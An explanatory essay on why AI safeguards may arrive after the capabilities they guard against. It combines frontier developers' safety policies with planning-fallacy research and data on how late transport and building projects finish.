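# Late AI safeguards: how schedule overruns add to the lead time that safety work needs

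## Why does the lead time depend on two uncertain dates?

Companies that build the most capable AI models, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, publish policies on how they intend to handle severe risks from those models. Most of the policies use capability thresholds and safeguards. A *capability threshold* is a level of AI ability that a developer or regulator has said requires stronger protection. A *safeguard* is a measure that lowers the risk from a capable model, such as software that blocks dangerous requests, or security that protects the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from theft.

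A developer who wants the safeguard working before a model crosses the capability threshold has to estimate both when the model will cross it and when the safeguard will be finished, and neither date is known. Forecasters of AI progress try to estimate the first date. The second depends on people and projects, so that estimate can be wrong for different reasons.

### A threshold and its safeguard

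The standard example is a model that would let people without specialist training make a biological weapon. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) set the threshold at a model able to "significantly help" people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate degree in science or engineering, to make or obtain chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons and use them. Such a model could greatly increase the number of people able to cause this sort of damage, and Anthropic saw no clear reason to expect defences to improve by as much.

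OpenAI's threshold is similar. A model reaches OpenAI's "High" level in biology and chemistry when it gives novices meaningful help in creating known threats, beyond what they could get from the tools of 2021. This definition appears in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a comparison of twelve companies' policies by METR, a Berkeley nonprofit that evaluates AI models.

The safeguard for this threshold is a set of classifiers, which are separate machine-learning models that check what a user types and what the main model writes. Anthropic published its plan for them in October 2024 and still keeps it on its policy page (Anthropic, 2026). Some classifiers update a danger score as each fragment of the answer appears, so the filtering can happen immediately. Slower, more thorough ones check the text afterwards. Anthropic also planned a procedure for patching new jailbreaks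 (tricks that get a model past its protections) and a vetting process for trusted users, such as safety testers, who need looser settings. These parts of the safeguard may be ready on different days.

### What the policies require, and by when

Anthropic published the first version of its policy in September 2023. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, the company committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level. Version 2.2, in force from May 2025 until February 2026, still tied safeguards to capability thresholds. In it, Anthropic committed not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm "unless we have implemented safety and security measures" that keep the risk acceptable. Anthropic also called the safeguards achievable "with sufficient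 investment and advance planning", but did not specify how much lead time they would need.

OpenAI's framework sets two deadlines for safeguards, according to the text METR quoted in December 2025. OpenAI does not deploy a model that reaches a High threshold until it has sufficiently minimised the associated risks. At the more severe "Critical" level, it requires safeguards during development, whether or not it plans to release the model. A company chooses its release date, so it can hold back a finished model until the classifiers are ready. It has much less flexibility when the safeguards must work while the model is still in training.

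Google DeepMind defines its thresholds, called Critical Capability Levels, as the points at which a model may pose a heightened risk of severe harm without mitigation. METR found that nine of the twelve policies include conditions for halting deployment and eight include them for halting development.

That count included Anthropic's Version 2.2, which the company has since replaced. The latest version Anthropic lists is its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), effective July 8, 2026. It still sets thresholds beside the protections they call for, but it now separates what Anthropic plans to do itself from what it recommends for the whole industry, and says Anthropic cannot commit to the recommendations unilaterally. The February 2026 rewrite also dropped the general promise to pause. For the novice-weapons threshold, now limited to chemical and biological weapons, Anthropic plans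 to maintain or improve the classifiers and other protections it already has. For the automated-research threshold, much of the listed work still has to be done, such as logging all critical AI development activity inside the company and having AI systems search the logs for trouble.

All of this is voluntary, but Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has proposed putting a similar tie into law. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, an Associated Press story from November 2026, quotes his call for blocking models that reach certain thresholds "without corresponding improvements in safety and security."

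### The arrival date can stay unclear after the fact

The capability date may be unclear even after it has passed. The automated-research threshold is an example. Anthropic will count it as met if its models could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, or if AI progress runs at twice its earlier rate for reasons that plausibly include the automation of research.

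*Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes a filing of November 10, 2026 in which Anthropic stated that it had met this threshold. Anthropic based this on what it expected from future models and on its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed in current models. The day before, it had published an assessment that placed its newest released model below the threshold, but called this uncertain. Zinner points out that both statements can be true. METR had examined somewhat older models with access to non-public data. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's mid-July models was low, but says it is plausible that they had already crossed the early warning threshold.

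A developer can deal with this uncertainty by acting before it is sure that a model has crossed a threshold. Under Version 2.2, if Anthropic could not show that a model was sufficiently far below a threshold, it had to act as though the model had crossed it. Anthropic acknowledged in a footnote that there might be a substantial period when no one could show that models were close, but the company could not rule out the danger. In February 2026, it reported that confidently ruling out one of its earlier research thresholds was becoming harder and more subjective. A rule like this is sensible, but it brings the deadline forward because the safeguard has to be ready when doubt begins, which may be well before the capability arrives.

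### One timeline with two errors

Suppose a developer starts work on a safeguard today, at month 0, and plans to finish it in 12 months. Its median forecast for the arrival of the dangerous capability is month 24. All the numbers here are invented. The *lead time*, from the start of the work to the forecast arrival, is 24 months. The *planned gap*, from the planned finish to the forecast arrival, is 12 months. The *overrun ratio* is the actual duration divided by the duration planned at the start, so if this safeguard takes 18 months, its ratio is 1.5.

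| What happens | Capability arrives | Safeguard finishes | Gap left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything goes to plan | month 24 | month 12 | 12 months |
| Capability comes 6 months early | month 18 | month 12 | 6 months |
| Safeguard runs 6 months late | month 24 | month 18 | 6 months |
| Both | month 18 | month 18 | none |

If a safeguard is planned to take 12 months and the dangerous capability is forecast to arrive in 24, the developer has a 12-month gap. One error alone would close that gap only if the work took twice as long as planned or the capability arrived in half the forecast time. But if the safeguard is six months late and the capability six months early, no gap remains, and one more month of slippage on either side gives the developer a dangerous model without its safeguard. Someone who tested each date separately for a six-month error would miss this, because six months of the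 gap would remain each time.

A capability is sometimes ready before its safeguards. Business Today's *Anthropic delays next AI model training by six weeks* reports that Anthropic has put off the general release of some of its frontier models until its systems for detecting and preventing misuse reach a higher standard.

The *median*, or P50, of an uncertain date or duration is the value that half of outcomes do not exceed, and the *P80* is the value that 80 percent do not exceed. If the P80 for a project is 18 months, one such project in five takes longer than that. The developer's 24 months is a median, so there is an even chance that the capability arrives sooner, and a safeguard finished exactly in month 24 would come too late about half the time.

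The two dates also carry opposite risks, since the harm comes from safeguards finishing late or capabilities arriving early. A cautious planner therefore uses the P80 date for the safeguard work and the P20 date for capabilities, which have only a one in five chance of arriving before then.

The plan gives 12 months with no indication of whether that is the team's median estimate, its best case, or the figure a manager asked for.

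### Bias and spread

An estimated completion date can be wrong because of *bias*, meaning that the typical project finishes late, or *spread*, meaning that projects differ in how late they are. Each needs a different remedy, and a planner who applies only one can still finish later than planned.

If ten hypothetical projects are each planned to take 12 months and all take 15, the estimates are biased but the overruns have no spread. The planner should allow 15 months instead of 12 and start three months earlier, and she then needs no reserve.

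Now suppose the ten projects take 8, 9, 10, 11, 12, 12, 14, 15, 17 and 20 months. The median is 12, so a 12-month estimate is right for the typical project and does not need to change. But four of the ten finish two to eight months late, and nobody can know at the start which ones will, so the schedule needs spare time. An allowance of 15 months covers eight of the ten projects, and covering the slowest takes 20. Most projects will not use the whole allowance, and providing it means starting earlier, when the team knows less about the model it has to protect against.

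A set of projects can have both faults. If each duration in that second list were three months longer, the median would be 15 months and the P80 would be 18. The planner should first move her date three months later, to the median, and then allow three more months to reach the P80. If she only moves the date to the median, she still has a 40% chance of running over. With both corrections, she plans for the work to take until month 18. If the capability is forecast for month 24, that leaves six months in case it arrives early, rather than the twelve the original plan seemed to offer.

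A single late project is not enough to tell whether bias or spread caused the delay. That requires a set of comparable finished projects, in which the distance between the median outcome and the plan measures the bias, and the differences between projects measure the spread.

The time needed to build safeguards will probably vary a good deal, because parts of the work are research. When Anthropic set a goal of building an internal method for finding jailbreaks, it wrote in its plan, now archived in *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026), that it had only moderate confidence and that progress "may be hard to predict". Teams may also lack a specification when the work ought to start. Anthropic acknowledges in Version 3.4 that it cannot yet give highly specific detail about which protections future capabilities will need, and a team can hardly estimate how long work will take before anyone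 has described it.

### What counts as finished

A safeguard's completion date means little unless "complete" is defined. "Complete" can mean that engineers have built the safeguard, that it runs everywhere it is needed, or that testers have tried to break it and shown that it holds up.

In version 2.2, Anthropic spelled out what its deployment protections had to achieve. The company had to build several layers of defence and document how every relevant model would meet the criteria in a partner's environment, where different safeguards might apply. It also had to show through red-teaming, in which testers play the attacker, that people with realistic resources were highly unlikely to be able to extract seriously dangerous help consistently. Anthropic did not specify the number of hours or the pass mark, so planners could not schedule a fixed length of time for the testing. The process then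 required a written report, a decision by the chief executive and the company's Responsible Scaling Officer, and a new approval at least once a year.

The archive of Anthropic's safety goals shows how the meaning of "done" can vary. One project was to explore a prototype of the company's key workflows under extreme security, including isolated networks and physical security controls. The part of the goal with a target date was more modest, an inventory of components with a first analysis of costs and timelines. Anthropic later marked the goal as completed and judged that it had "broadly achieved" the substance. It had built prototype environments and an inventory of controls, but it had prioritised other work over the physical controls and had only begun putting the inventoried controls into production. The project was largely done if "done" means built, with a scope cut (meeting a date by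 delivering less than was first planned), but barely started if it means deployed. For the jailbreak-finding method, by contrast, Anthropic decided in advance that the proof would be a report comparing the method's findings with those of outside participants in its bug bounty, a programme that pays people for reporting weaknesses.

The safeguard date that matters most for comparison with the capability date is the day when the safeguard runs everywhere the model does and has survived a serious attempt to break it. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, says the risk of misuse depends on both which safeguards developers put in place and how they test them. Earlier dates still have some value, since an untested classifier on the main product may already stop many attempts, but they can make a late project look on time. If a team plans for 12 months, has a working classifier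 at month 12, extends it to every product by month 15 and passes its red-teaming at month 18, its overrun ratio is 1.0, 1.25 or 1.5, depending on which date it counts as the finish.

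## Why do people underestimate how long their own work will take?

Once a team has agreed on what "finished" means, one of the people who will do the work usually sets the date. People in that position tend to predict that their task will finish sooner than similar past tasks did, an error that the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky named the *planning fallacy*. In *Intuitive Prediction* (1977), a report for the US Defense Department that was published as a paper in 1979, they noted that scientists and writers keep underestimating how long their projects will take, even after missing many earlier schedules.

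### Reasoning from the plan or from the record

Kahneman and Tversky traced the error to the kind of information people use. A forecaster who takes the *inside view*, as psychologists now call it, adds up the time each part of the project should need. One who takes the *outside view* ignores most of those details and asks how long similar projects took.

The inside view tends to give dates that are too early because a plan describes the case in which nothing goes wrong. A building opens on time only if no delivery is late, no one strikes and the weather holds. If ten such problems each have an independent 10% chance of delaying a project, the chance that at least one of them does is 65%. A planner who dismisses each problem as unlikely will choose a date she has only about a one in three chance of meeting.

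Most planners know that projects overrun, and add some slack. Kahneman and Tversky thought the slack was rarely enough, because people judge it against their first estimate. A team that first estimated 12 months will think 14 is careful and 20 is absurd, even if similar projects took 20. Knowing a project well makes this worse, because its peculiarities make other projects seem irrelevant. Kahneman and Tversky suggested asking by what percentage the project will overrun, instead of how long it will take, because overruns are easier to compare across unlike projects. This idea was later developed into a method called reference-class forecasting.

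In 1977 this was mostly argument. Kahneman and Tversky cited one study of engineers, and they warned that nobody had systematically evaluated their corrections.

### What students predicted and what they did

Buehler, Griffin and Ross (1994), in *Exploring the "Planning Fallacy"*, tested the idea on 37 psychology students at the University of Waterloo in Canada who were near the end of an honours thesis. The researchers telephoned the students and asked each for three dates: their most accurate prediction of when they would hand the thesis in, a date assuming everything went as well as possible, and a date assuming everything went as poorly as possible. The course coordinator recorded when each thesis arrived.

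On average, the students predicted that they would need 33.9 days and took 55.5, so the remaining work took about 1.6 times as long as predicted. Their best-case predictions averaged 27.4 days and their worst-case predictions 48.6. Eleven of the 37 students (29.7%) finished by the date they had given as their most accurate prediction, and four (10.8%) finished by their best-case date. The averages understate the delay because they exclude four students who still had not finished two semesters after the call.

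Only 18 of the 37 students (48.7%) finished even by the date they had predicted if everything went wrong. If these worst-case dates had been about 90% reliable, about 33 students would have met them. On average, students finished a week after their worst-case date, though a difference that small could be chance in a sample of this size.

The students predicted their finishing dates poorly, but those who expected to take longer than the others usually did (the correlation between predicted and actual days was 0.77).

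Buehler and colleagues found the same error, usually smaller, when they asked other students about shorter tasks:

| Task | Days predicted | Days taken | Finished by own date | Average stated certainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honours thesis | 33.9 | 55.5 | 29.7% | not asked |
| Academic work the student chose | 5.8 | 10.7 | 37.1% | 74.1% |
| Everyday tasks, such as fixing a bicycle | 5.0 | 9.2 | 42.5% | 69.9% |
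| School project | 6.0 | 7.1 | 43.6% | 83.5% |
| One-hour computer tutorial | 5.5 | 6.8 | 29.3% | not asked |

The students seem to have believed the dates they gave, rather than just hoping to meet them or trying to look good. Buehler and colleagues told some of those in the second and third rows that the study would check their accuracy, and these students were just as optimistic as the rest. Students with a school project also said they were 84% sure of their dates on average, although only 44% of them were right.

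*Backward planning*, a more recent set of experiments on prediction, lists several studies in which people underestimated how long personal, academic and work-related tasks would take. Some of these studies, including Byram's in 1997 and Kruger and Evans's in 2004, came from outside the original group.

Deadlines strongly affected when the students worked. Sixty-two of them had academic tasks with an outside deadline. On average, the deadline was 12.9 days away, and the students predicted they would finish in 5.9 days but took 11.0. About four in five met the deadline, but fewer than two in five met their own prediction. The thesis had no such deadline and ran over by the most days, though it was also the longest task.

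### Why past delays do not change the forecast

Buehler and colleagues had the students with a school project talk into a tape recorder as they predicted when they would finish. Of their thoughts, 71% were about plans for the work, 3% were about possible problems, and 7% were about past projects, nearly all of which had gone well. These students had hardly considered a pessimistic scenario, so they had little to discount. The interviewer had explicitly asked the thesis students to imagine one, but they mostly imagined something too mild.

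People also explain away their past delays. When the students recalled a late project of their own, they blamed causes that were more temporary and more specific to that project than those they gave for a friend's lateness. If a colleague's illness delayed last year's project, that delay seems irrelevant to how long this year's will take.

Buehler and colleagues tested whether reminding people of their record before they predict makes their predictions more accurate. They gave 123 students one or two weeks to complete the computer tutorial. A control group only predicted when they would finish. A second group first described how close to the deadline they usually finished such assignments, and was told to keep this in mind. The reminder made almost no difference, and this group predicted 5.3 days but took 6.3. The third group also had to work out when they would finish if they behaved as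 usual, and to write a plausible story of how that would happen. They predicted 7.0 days and took 7.0, and 60% of them finished on time, compared with 29% of the control group.

However, individual predictions were no more accurate. They missed by an average of 1.9 days in the third group and 1.8 in the control group. The exercise removed the bias but left the spread unchanged, because some students now predicted dates that were too late. It is also unclear why the exercise worked. No group wrote a gloomy story without referring to their own past, so the story alone may have been enough.

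People overestimate how long other people's work will take. In the last of the five studies, each of 123 observers predicted when a student from the control group would finish the tutorial. The observers predicted 8.5 days on average and the students predicted 5.5, but the students actually took 6.8. About half of the observers mentioned the student's record, while only one of the 41 students had done so. *Planning Fallacy*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, recommends asking an experienced outsider how long similar projects took. In this study, the outsiders' predictions were safer but no more accurate. An outsider's date may still be the better choice for a safeguard, since finishing early does much less harm than finishing after the capability arrives.

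Some psychologists think instead that people do consult the past but remember tasks as shorter than they were. If they are right, asking a team to think back to its last project will repeat the error, and only written records will help. The tutorial experiment does not fit this explanation well. The students recalled that they typically finished about one day before a deadline, but they finished roughly three to five days before the deadline in the experiment, so they remembered themselves as slower than they turned out to be. However, they were recalling how close to deadlines they finished rather than how long the work took.

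*Time Predictions* (Halkjelsvik and Jørgensen, 2018), a review of the research, provides better evidence on durations. In one experiment, pianists predicted how long it would take to play pieces they had brought with them. Their predictions were 48% too high for pieces they had learned recently and 19% too low for pieces they knew extremely well. In another, people who had folded nine paper rabbits underestimated how long three more would take, whereas people who had folded only one overestimated. Halkjelsvik and Jørgensen suggest that with practice people store a task in memory as a few large chunks and overlook the details. The experienced participants were still more accurate overall, and nobody had told them their actual times. Knowing those times might have corrected the error.

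### When people overestimate

The result for the pianists' recent pieces fits the wider research. Halkjelsvik and Jørgensen reviewed the published studies and found no general tendency to predict too little time or too much. Predictions were off by around 20 to 30% on average, some too low and others too high. For small software tasks, predictions were unbiased or too high, but in software projects of at least 100 work hours, the median overrun was about 20%.

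The size of the task seems to explain much of the error. Fradera (2011), in *Productivity forecasts depend on whether you focus on work completed or time taken*, writes that people usually overestimate how long small tasks will take and underestimate large ones. He also reports a study by Halkjelsvik and colleagues in which this pattern reversed when people predicted how much they would get done in a fixed period. They expected to be less productive over a long period than over a short one. So a manager who asks "how much of this can you have ready by June?" may get a more cautious answer than one who asks when all of it will be ready.

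The difference also has more ordinary causes. Little can go wrong in a ten-minute laboratory task, while a large project has more steps that a planner can forget. People also shift their estimates away from errors that have unpleasant consequences. Restaurant staff, for example, exaggerate waiting times because customers get angry when they wait longer than promised.

Even if the typical estimate is unbiased and half of all tasks finish early, the total time lost over many tasks will also tend to exceed the total time saved. This is because a task expected to take two hours can run six hours over, but can finish at most two hours early.

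### Two explanations without a psychological error

Some late projects had an honest, sensible estimate that never reached the plan. A team may deliberately understate the time because a realistic figure would lose it the approval, the staff or the contract. Halkjelsvik and Jørgensen cite two small surveys. In one, 66% of IT professionals admitted having lied about cost or time predictions, while the other found that such distortions were rare. Kahneman and Tversky pointed out that people often underestimate even when they are penalized for it, which is hard to explain as deliberate understatement.

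Selection can produce the same result even when every estimate is honest. Suppose three teams propose different designs for a safeguard. Each design would take 12 months, and the teams estimate 9, 12 and 15, so the average estimate is right. If the company picks the design with the earliest date, the project will take 12 months against a plan of 9, an overrun ratio of 1.33. Halkjelsvik and Jørgensen quote the manager of a software company who complained that it won contracts only when it had been too optimistic. They calculate that a firm competing with several others for a typical software project might need to add about 15% to its estimate to compensate. The lowest estimate may still be the right choice. When they asked seven companies to bid for the same project, the lowest prediction was 18% of the median, and the company that made it finished on time and did good work.

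These explanations are hard to separate by looking at finished projects. A report on 31 large Norwegian road projects found that on average they cost exactly what was budgeted at the start of construction, but 53% more than the earlier estimates parliament saw when it decided whether to build them. Planners may have lowered the early estimates to get approval, parliament may have preferred roads that looked cheap, or planners may simply have known less at that stage.

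Other evidence could distinguish these explanations. If people understate on purpose, their official date should be earlier than the one they give in private when money depends on its accuracy, and the gap should shrink when they have nothing to gain from understating. If selection is responsible, estimates for all the proposals, including the rejected ones, should be about right on average, and overruns should grow with the number of competing proposals. For the roads, testing this would mean checking the estimates for projects that parliament rejected. If the cause is a psychological error, people should still underestimate when they can't choose the task and have no reason to understate the time.

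The computer tutorial comes close to meeting that last condition. Every student had the same assignment and earned the same course credit whatever they predicted, yet the control group still took about a quarter longer than they expected. This is good evidence that the psychological error exists, but weak evidence that it accounts for most of the delay in large projects, where people compete for approval and somebody chooses among plans.

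### From students to teams of engineers

The student studies measured when students finished a task, which is slightly different from what a project manager means by duration. The tutorial took about an hour of work, but the students finished it after nearly a week because they misjudged when they would get round to it. Engineers on a large project face a similar problem when other work takes priority, as happened with the physical controls in Anthropic's extreme-security prototype. But a full-time team controls its calendar better than a student does, so this part of the error should be smaller.

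Professionals also underestimate how long work will take. Buehler and colleagues cite a 1970 study by Kidd in which engineers consistently underestimated how long teams would take to overhaul power station equipment. They caution that these were group judgments, which are often more extreme than those of individuals. Working in a group therefore does not guarantee a more realistic estimate.

Experience helps people estimate more accurately if it comes from similar work. In the research that Halkjelsvik and Jørgensen reviewed, software professionals who had worked on similar projects gave higher and more realistic estimates, partly because they could name more of the steps required. Years in the field added little. Relevant experience is scarce for new kinds of safeguard, since few people have built one. Training has also had disappointing results. The Personal Software Process, a well-known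 programme, has software developers record their predicted and actual times and analyse the differences, but independent studies found no improvement in their accuracy.

A safety team also works under pressures that tend to shorten its estimates. People predict that they will work faster when a task is important or when they are in a hurry, but they don't speed up as much as they predict. In one experiment, people who were offered money to fold paper quickly predicted shorter times than an unpaid group, but both groups took about the same time.

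The finding about students and deadlines applies less well to safeguard teams, because the students knew when their essays were due. A safeguard team may have a launch date, which works much like a due date, but no one can tell it when the capability will arrive. Without a launch date, the team is more like the thesis writers. Even when a team meets its deadline, it may do so by cutting scope. Halkjelsvik and Jørgensen note that managers held accountable for the accuracy of their estimates sometimes reduce the content or quality of the work to fit them.

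### What a "90 percent sure" date is worth

Managers often ask for a date that the team is 90% sure of, hoping it will include extra time for delays. Research on stated ranges gives little reason to rely on this. Kahneman and Tversky describe studies in which people gave a range that they were 98% sure contained an unknown quantity, such as the population of a country. The true value typically fell outside the range more than 25% of the time, instead of the expected 2% or so. People start from their best guess and don't adjust it enough, and they often assume normal conditions without saying so. Urging them to widen their ranges had little effect.

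Weather forecasters are an exception. The next day's temperature fell within their predicted ranges about as often as they expected. They forecast the same thing every day and soon learn the outcome, while a safeguard team may finish one or two comparable projects in several years.

Kahneman and Tversky also gave a formula for how narrow a range ought to be. If *c* is the width of the range that covers 90% of similar projects, and *ρ* is the correlation between a forecaster's predictions and the outcomes, the 90% range for one project should have the width

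*c* × √(1 − *ρ*²).

With a correlation of 0.4, the range should still be 92% as wide as the range for the whole class. Even with the thesis students' correlation of 0.77, it should be about 64% as wide. The formula assumes that errors follow a bell curve, which is optimistic for projects because they can run very late but not very early. A team's range is almost certainly too narrow if it is a small fraction of the spread among similar projects.

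None of these experiments asked engineers for a 90% date on a project lasting many months, so any figure for such projects is partly a guess. Students who were 70 to 84% sure of their dates met them 37 to 44% of the time, and the thesis students met their worst-case dates about half the time. Engineers who have built something similar should do better. A team building a new kind of safeguard could reasonably start by treating its 90% date as a median, unless its past estimates have been more accurate.

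In the earlier example of ten projects with both bias and spread, the median was 15 months, so a team that says it is 90 percent sure of finishing such a project by month 15 has an even chance of doing so. A planner who needs 90 percent confidence would have to allow until month 20.

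## How late do large projects finish, and does forecasting from past projects help?

To correct its dates in this way, a team needs a record of how late comparable projects finished. There is a fairly good one for railways, roads and bridges. Bent Flyvbjerg, an Oxford professor who studies very large projects, started with the costs of 258 transport projects in 2002 and had data on 2,062 by 2016 (Flyvbjerg, Ansar and colleagues, 2018, *Five Things You Should Know about Cost Overrun*).

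Most of that research is about costs. The main source on schedules is the UK Department for Transport's *Updating the Evidence Behind the Optimism Bias Uplifts for Transport Appraisals* (2020). An *uplift* is a percentage that planners add to an estimate because past estimates were too low. Oxford Global Projects, a consultancy whose database now includes Flyvbjerg's, wrote the update for the department. The previous edition, from 2004, covered only costs.

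### How late transport and building projects finish

Oxford Global Projects measured the time from the decision to build until the project opened, and divided it by the time planned when that decision was made. A 20% overrun is therefore an overrun ratio of 1.2. The projects come from many countries, and a few are very old (one building dates from 1851).

| Project type | Projects | Share that finished late | Average overrun | Median overrun | P80 overrun |
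|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Railways | 133 | 6 in 10 | 28% | 20% | 61% |
| Roads | 340 | 7 in 10 | 20% | 11% | 57% |
| Bridges and tunnels | 54 | 6 in 10 | 17% | 4% | 40% |
| Buildings | 112 | 6 in 10 | 32% | 5% | 68% |
| Trains and carriages | 20 | 2 in 10 | 4% | 0% | 0% |

A railway scheduled to take five years from final approval has an even chance of opening within six years and a one in five chance of taking more than eight.

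Railway projects typically finish late, and their delays vary widely. Bridges, tunnels and buildings typically finish within about 5% of their planned time, but their delays also vary widely. For a building planned to take three years, allowing for the median delay adds less than two months, while allowing for the P80, the delay that 80% of projects stay within, adds just over two years. A planner who knew only that the typical building is nearly on time would allow far too little time for delays. IT projects in the same database also typically finish close to schedule, with widely varying delays.

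These projects did somewhat better than the thesis students, who took about 1.6 times as long as they predicted. But the averages in the table leave out the fastest and slowest 5% of projects. The department asked De Reyck, Grushka-Cockayne and other academics to check the update. In *Peer Review Optimism Bias Research* (2021), they objected to this trimming because extreme results are part of the risk. Trimming does not affect the medians or P80s, so those are safer to use.

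British projects seem to finish closer to their planned dates. Eight railways overran by 9% on average with a P80 of 17%, seven roads opened slightly early on average, and twelve buildings had a P80 of 29%. Oxford Global Projects considers fewer than 20 projects too few for forecasting and recommends the international figures instead. That is reasonable, but British planners who use those figures may add too much time. De Reyck and colleagues suggested using British data once there is enough of it, because countries may define their budgets differently at each stage of approval and Britain's stages are fairly standardised.

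The figures also describe large projects, and De Reyck and colleagues warned that the uplifts may not suit smaller ones. They asked for the size and duration of the projects the uplifts were based on. Oxford Global Projects had excluded 5,294 jobs on the existing British rail network, with a median cost of £650,000, because most were maintenance and enhancement work, which differs greatly from building a new line.

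### How the starting point changes the figure

A project's overrun depends on which schedule it is measured against. Suppose a ministry announces a bridge that will open in 60 months. Two years later it gives final approval, and by then the opening date has moved to month 72. The bridge opens in month 84. Measured from the announcement, the project took 84 months instead of 60, an overrun of 40%. Measured from final approval, it took 60 months instead of 48, an overrun of 25%. The second figure is lower because it leaves out the year that the project lost before approval.

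A later baseline can also make the overrun look larger as a percentage. If the ministry had kept the original date at final approval and the bridge had opened in month 72, it would be 12 months late from either baseline. That delay is 20% of the 60 months first announced, but 33% of the 36 months that remained at approval.

The British government approves a transport scheme three times, first in outline, then in a more detailed outline, and finally when it decides to build. Oxford Global Projects published P80 schedule overruns for each stage:

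| Project type | From first outline approval | From second outline approval | From final approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Railways | 73% | 78% | 61% |
| Roads | 69% | 74% | 57% |
| Bridges and tunnels | 52% | 57% | 40% |
| Buildings | 80% | 85% | 68% |
| Trains and carriages | 12% | 17% | 0% |

These numbers support the idea that early dates are less reliable, but less strongly than they appear to. In every row, the first figure is exactly 12 points above the last, and the second is exactly 17 points above the last. Five kinds of project are unlikely to show identical differences by chance, so Oxford Global Projects probably estimated one general adjustment for each stage and added it to every type. De Reyck and colleagues noticed something similar in the accompanying spreadsheet, where values for different stages matched to 13 decimal places. A planner can use the table to see that an early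 date needs more room, but not to work out how much more a railway needs than a road.

The medians are the same at every stage. In the update, Oxford Global Projects attributes this to planners staying close to their first estimate, and to only a minority of projects having the large scope changes that disrupt a plan. De Reyck and colleagues found this plausible, but in their own data on the costs of British rail projects, the typical error did change between the first two stages. They suggested investigating the discrepancy.

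Measured cost overruns can depend on the baseline even more than schedule overruns do. On average, the Norwegian roads were on budget against one estimate and 53% over budget against another.

It also matters whether the estimate includes a reserve. In a covering note to a study of railway costs, the Department for Transport pointed out that researchers compare the final cost with an estimate that excludes contingency, the money set aside for things going wrong. A 20% overrun on that measure therefore does not mean the full budget was 20% too low. With the uplifts and contingencies then in use, costs rose by only 7% on average. For schedules, Oxford Global Projects did not remove any slack that planners had built into the planned completion date, so its figures show how much time projects needed beyond that slack.

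### Do Flyvbjerg's samples exaggerate overruns?

If the database contains too many troubled projects, the schedule figures are too high. People have argued about this mostly in relation to costs. Flyvbjerg's best-known finding is that 86% of large transport projects go over budget, with an average overrun of 28% after inflation. In 2018 Peter Love and Dominic Ahiaga-Dagbui called this sort of claim "fake news", and Flyvbjerg replied with 13 co-authors.

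Flyvbjerg measures overruns from the budget at the decision to build. Love and Ahiaga-Dagbui argued that this inflates them and that he should have used the budget in the construction contract. Flyvbjerg and colleagues replied that the contract budget is useful for judging how well the contractor performed, while the earlier budget is needed to judge whether the people who approved the project knew what it would cost. They also noted that governments often commit themselves well before the formal decision, when estimates are even lower. Their reply is a good one and applies to schedules too, because someone deciding when to start work needs to know how wrong estimates are at that stage, not how well a contractor performs later.

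The objection that the sample is unrepresentative is harder to dismiss. Flyvbjerg and colleagues concede it, since they included every project with reliable data instead of drawing at random. They believe this makes their figures too low, because well-run projects keep better records, keeping records may itself help a project, managers of bad projects have reasons to withhold their data, and managers who do share data can choose the most flattering numbers.

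All four reasons are plausible, but nobody has measured their effect, and other selection effects work in the opposite direction. Flyvbjerg and colleagues describe a study of Utah highways that deliberately included every project with an unusually large overrun, and a Florida study that covered only projects that had run over. They rightly left such studies out of their own data, but these examples show that researchers sometimes select projects because they overran, so the claim that the database understates overruns remains a guess.

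Love and Ahiaga-Dagbui also thought the original sample was too small and should have had 383 projects. They were mistaken, because the sample size a survey needs hardly depends on the size of the population when the population is large. Flyvbjerg and colleagues replied that any sample is big enough if the result is statistically significant. Statistical significance addresses chance but not selection bias, which could remain even with a thousand more projects collected in the same way.

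Outside evidence supports the direction of the finding better than its exact size. In one of Love's own studies, 55 of 58 Australian transport projects went over budget, even though he measured from the contract. The Grattan Institute, an Australian think tank, collected data on 51 projects by hand and found that 65% had overrun, by an average of 52%. In a set of 542 projects from a consultancy, it found that only 34% had overrun, but its researchers had removed 56 projects with very large overruns from that set. They also assumed no early overrun for the 68% of projects that had no data on early costs, and they acknowledged that their figures might be too low.

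The two sides also disagree about what causes overruns. Love and Ahiaga-Dagbui blame changes in scope and the complexity of the work. Flyvbjerg and colleagues call these intermediate causes, and say the root cause is that planners keep underestimating them, out of optimism or to get a project approved. They argue mainly that honest mistakes would produce estimates that are too high about as often as too low, whereas the actual estimates are overwhelmingly too low. They also cite interviews in which planners admitted to changing forecasts to please their superiors.

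The lopsided errors rule out random mistakes around a correct estimate, but they do not show that the planners were biased, because picking the cheapest-looking proposals would produce the same pattern. The interviews show that some planners distort their figures, but not how many. Love, Ika and Ahiaga-Dagbui (2019) continued to argue in *On de-bunking ‘fake news’ in a post truth era* that the case for the planning fallacy rests on flawed methods.

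Large transport projects usually seem to cost more than the budget approved for them, and a minority seem to cost far more. The "nine out of ten" figure comes from one set of projects and does not establish a general rule, least of all for schedules, since six or seven in ten projects in the same database finished late. The cause of the overruns is still unsettled. The exact numbers also call for caution because the data are confidential. De Reyck and colleagues judged the analysis done for the department rigorous on the whole, but they could not repeat it.

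### How reference-class forecasting works

A forecaster can allow for delays without knowing what causes them, as long as the same causes will affect the next project. Reference-class forecasting, which grew out of Kahneman and Tversky's suggestion, does this by correcting a plan with the overruns of similar finished projects. Flyvbjerg describes its first use in project management in *From Nobel Prize to project management*. In *TAG Unit A1.2 Scheme Costs*, the British Department for Transport now tells transport planners to base their uplifts on statistics from similar projects. Alexander Budzier, one of Flyvbjerg's co-authors, sets out the procedure for costs in the slide deck *Challenges, Causes, Cures*, and it works the same way for time.

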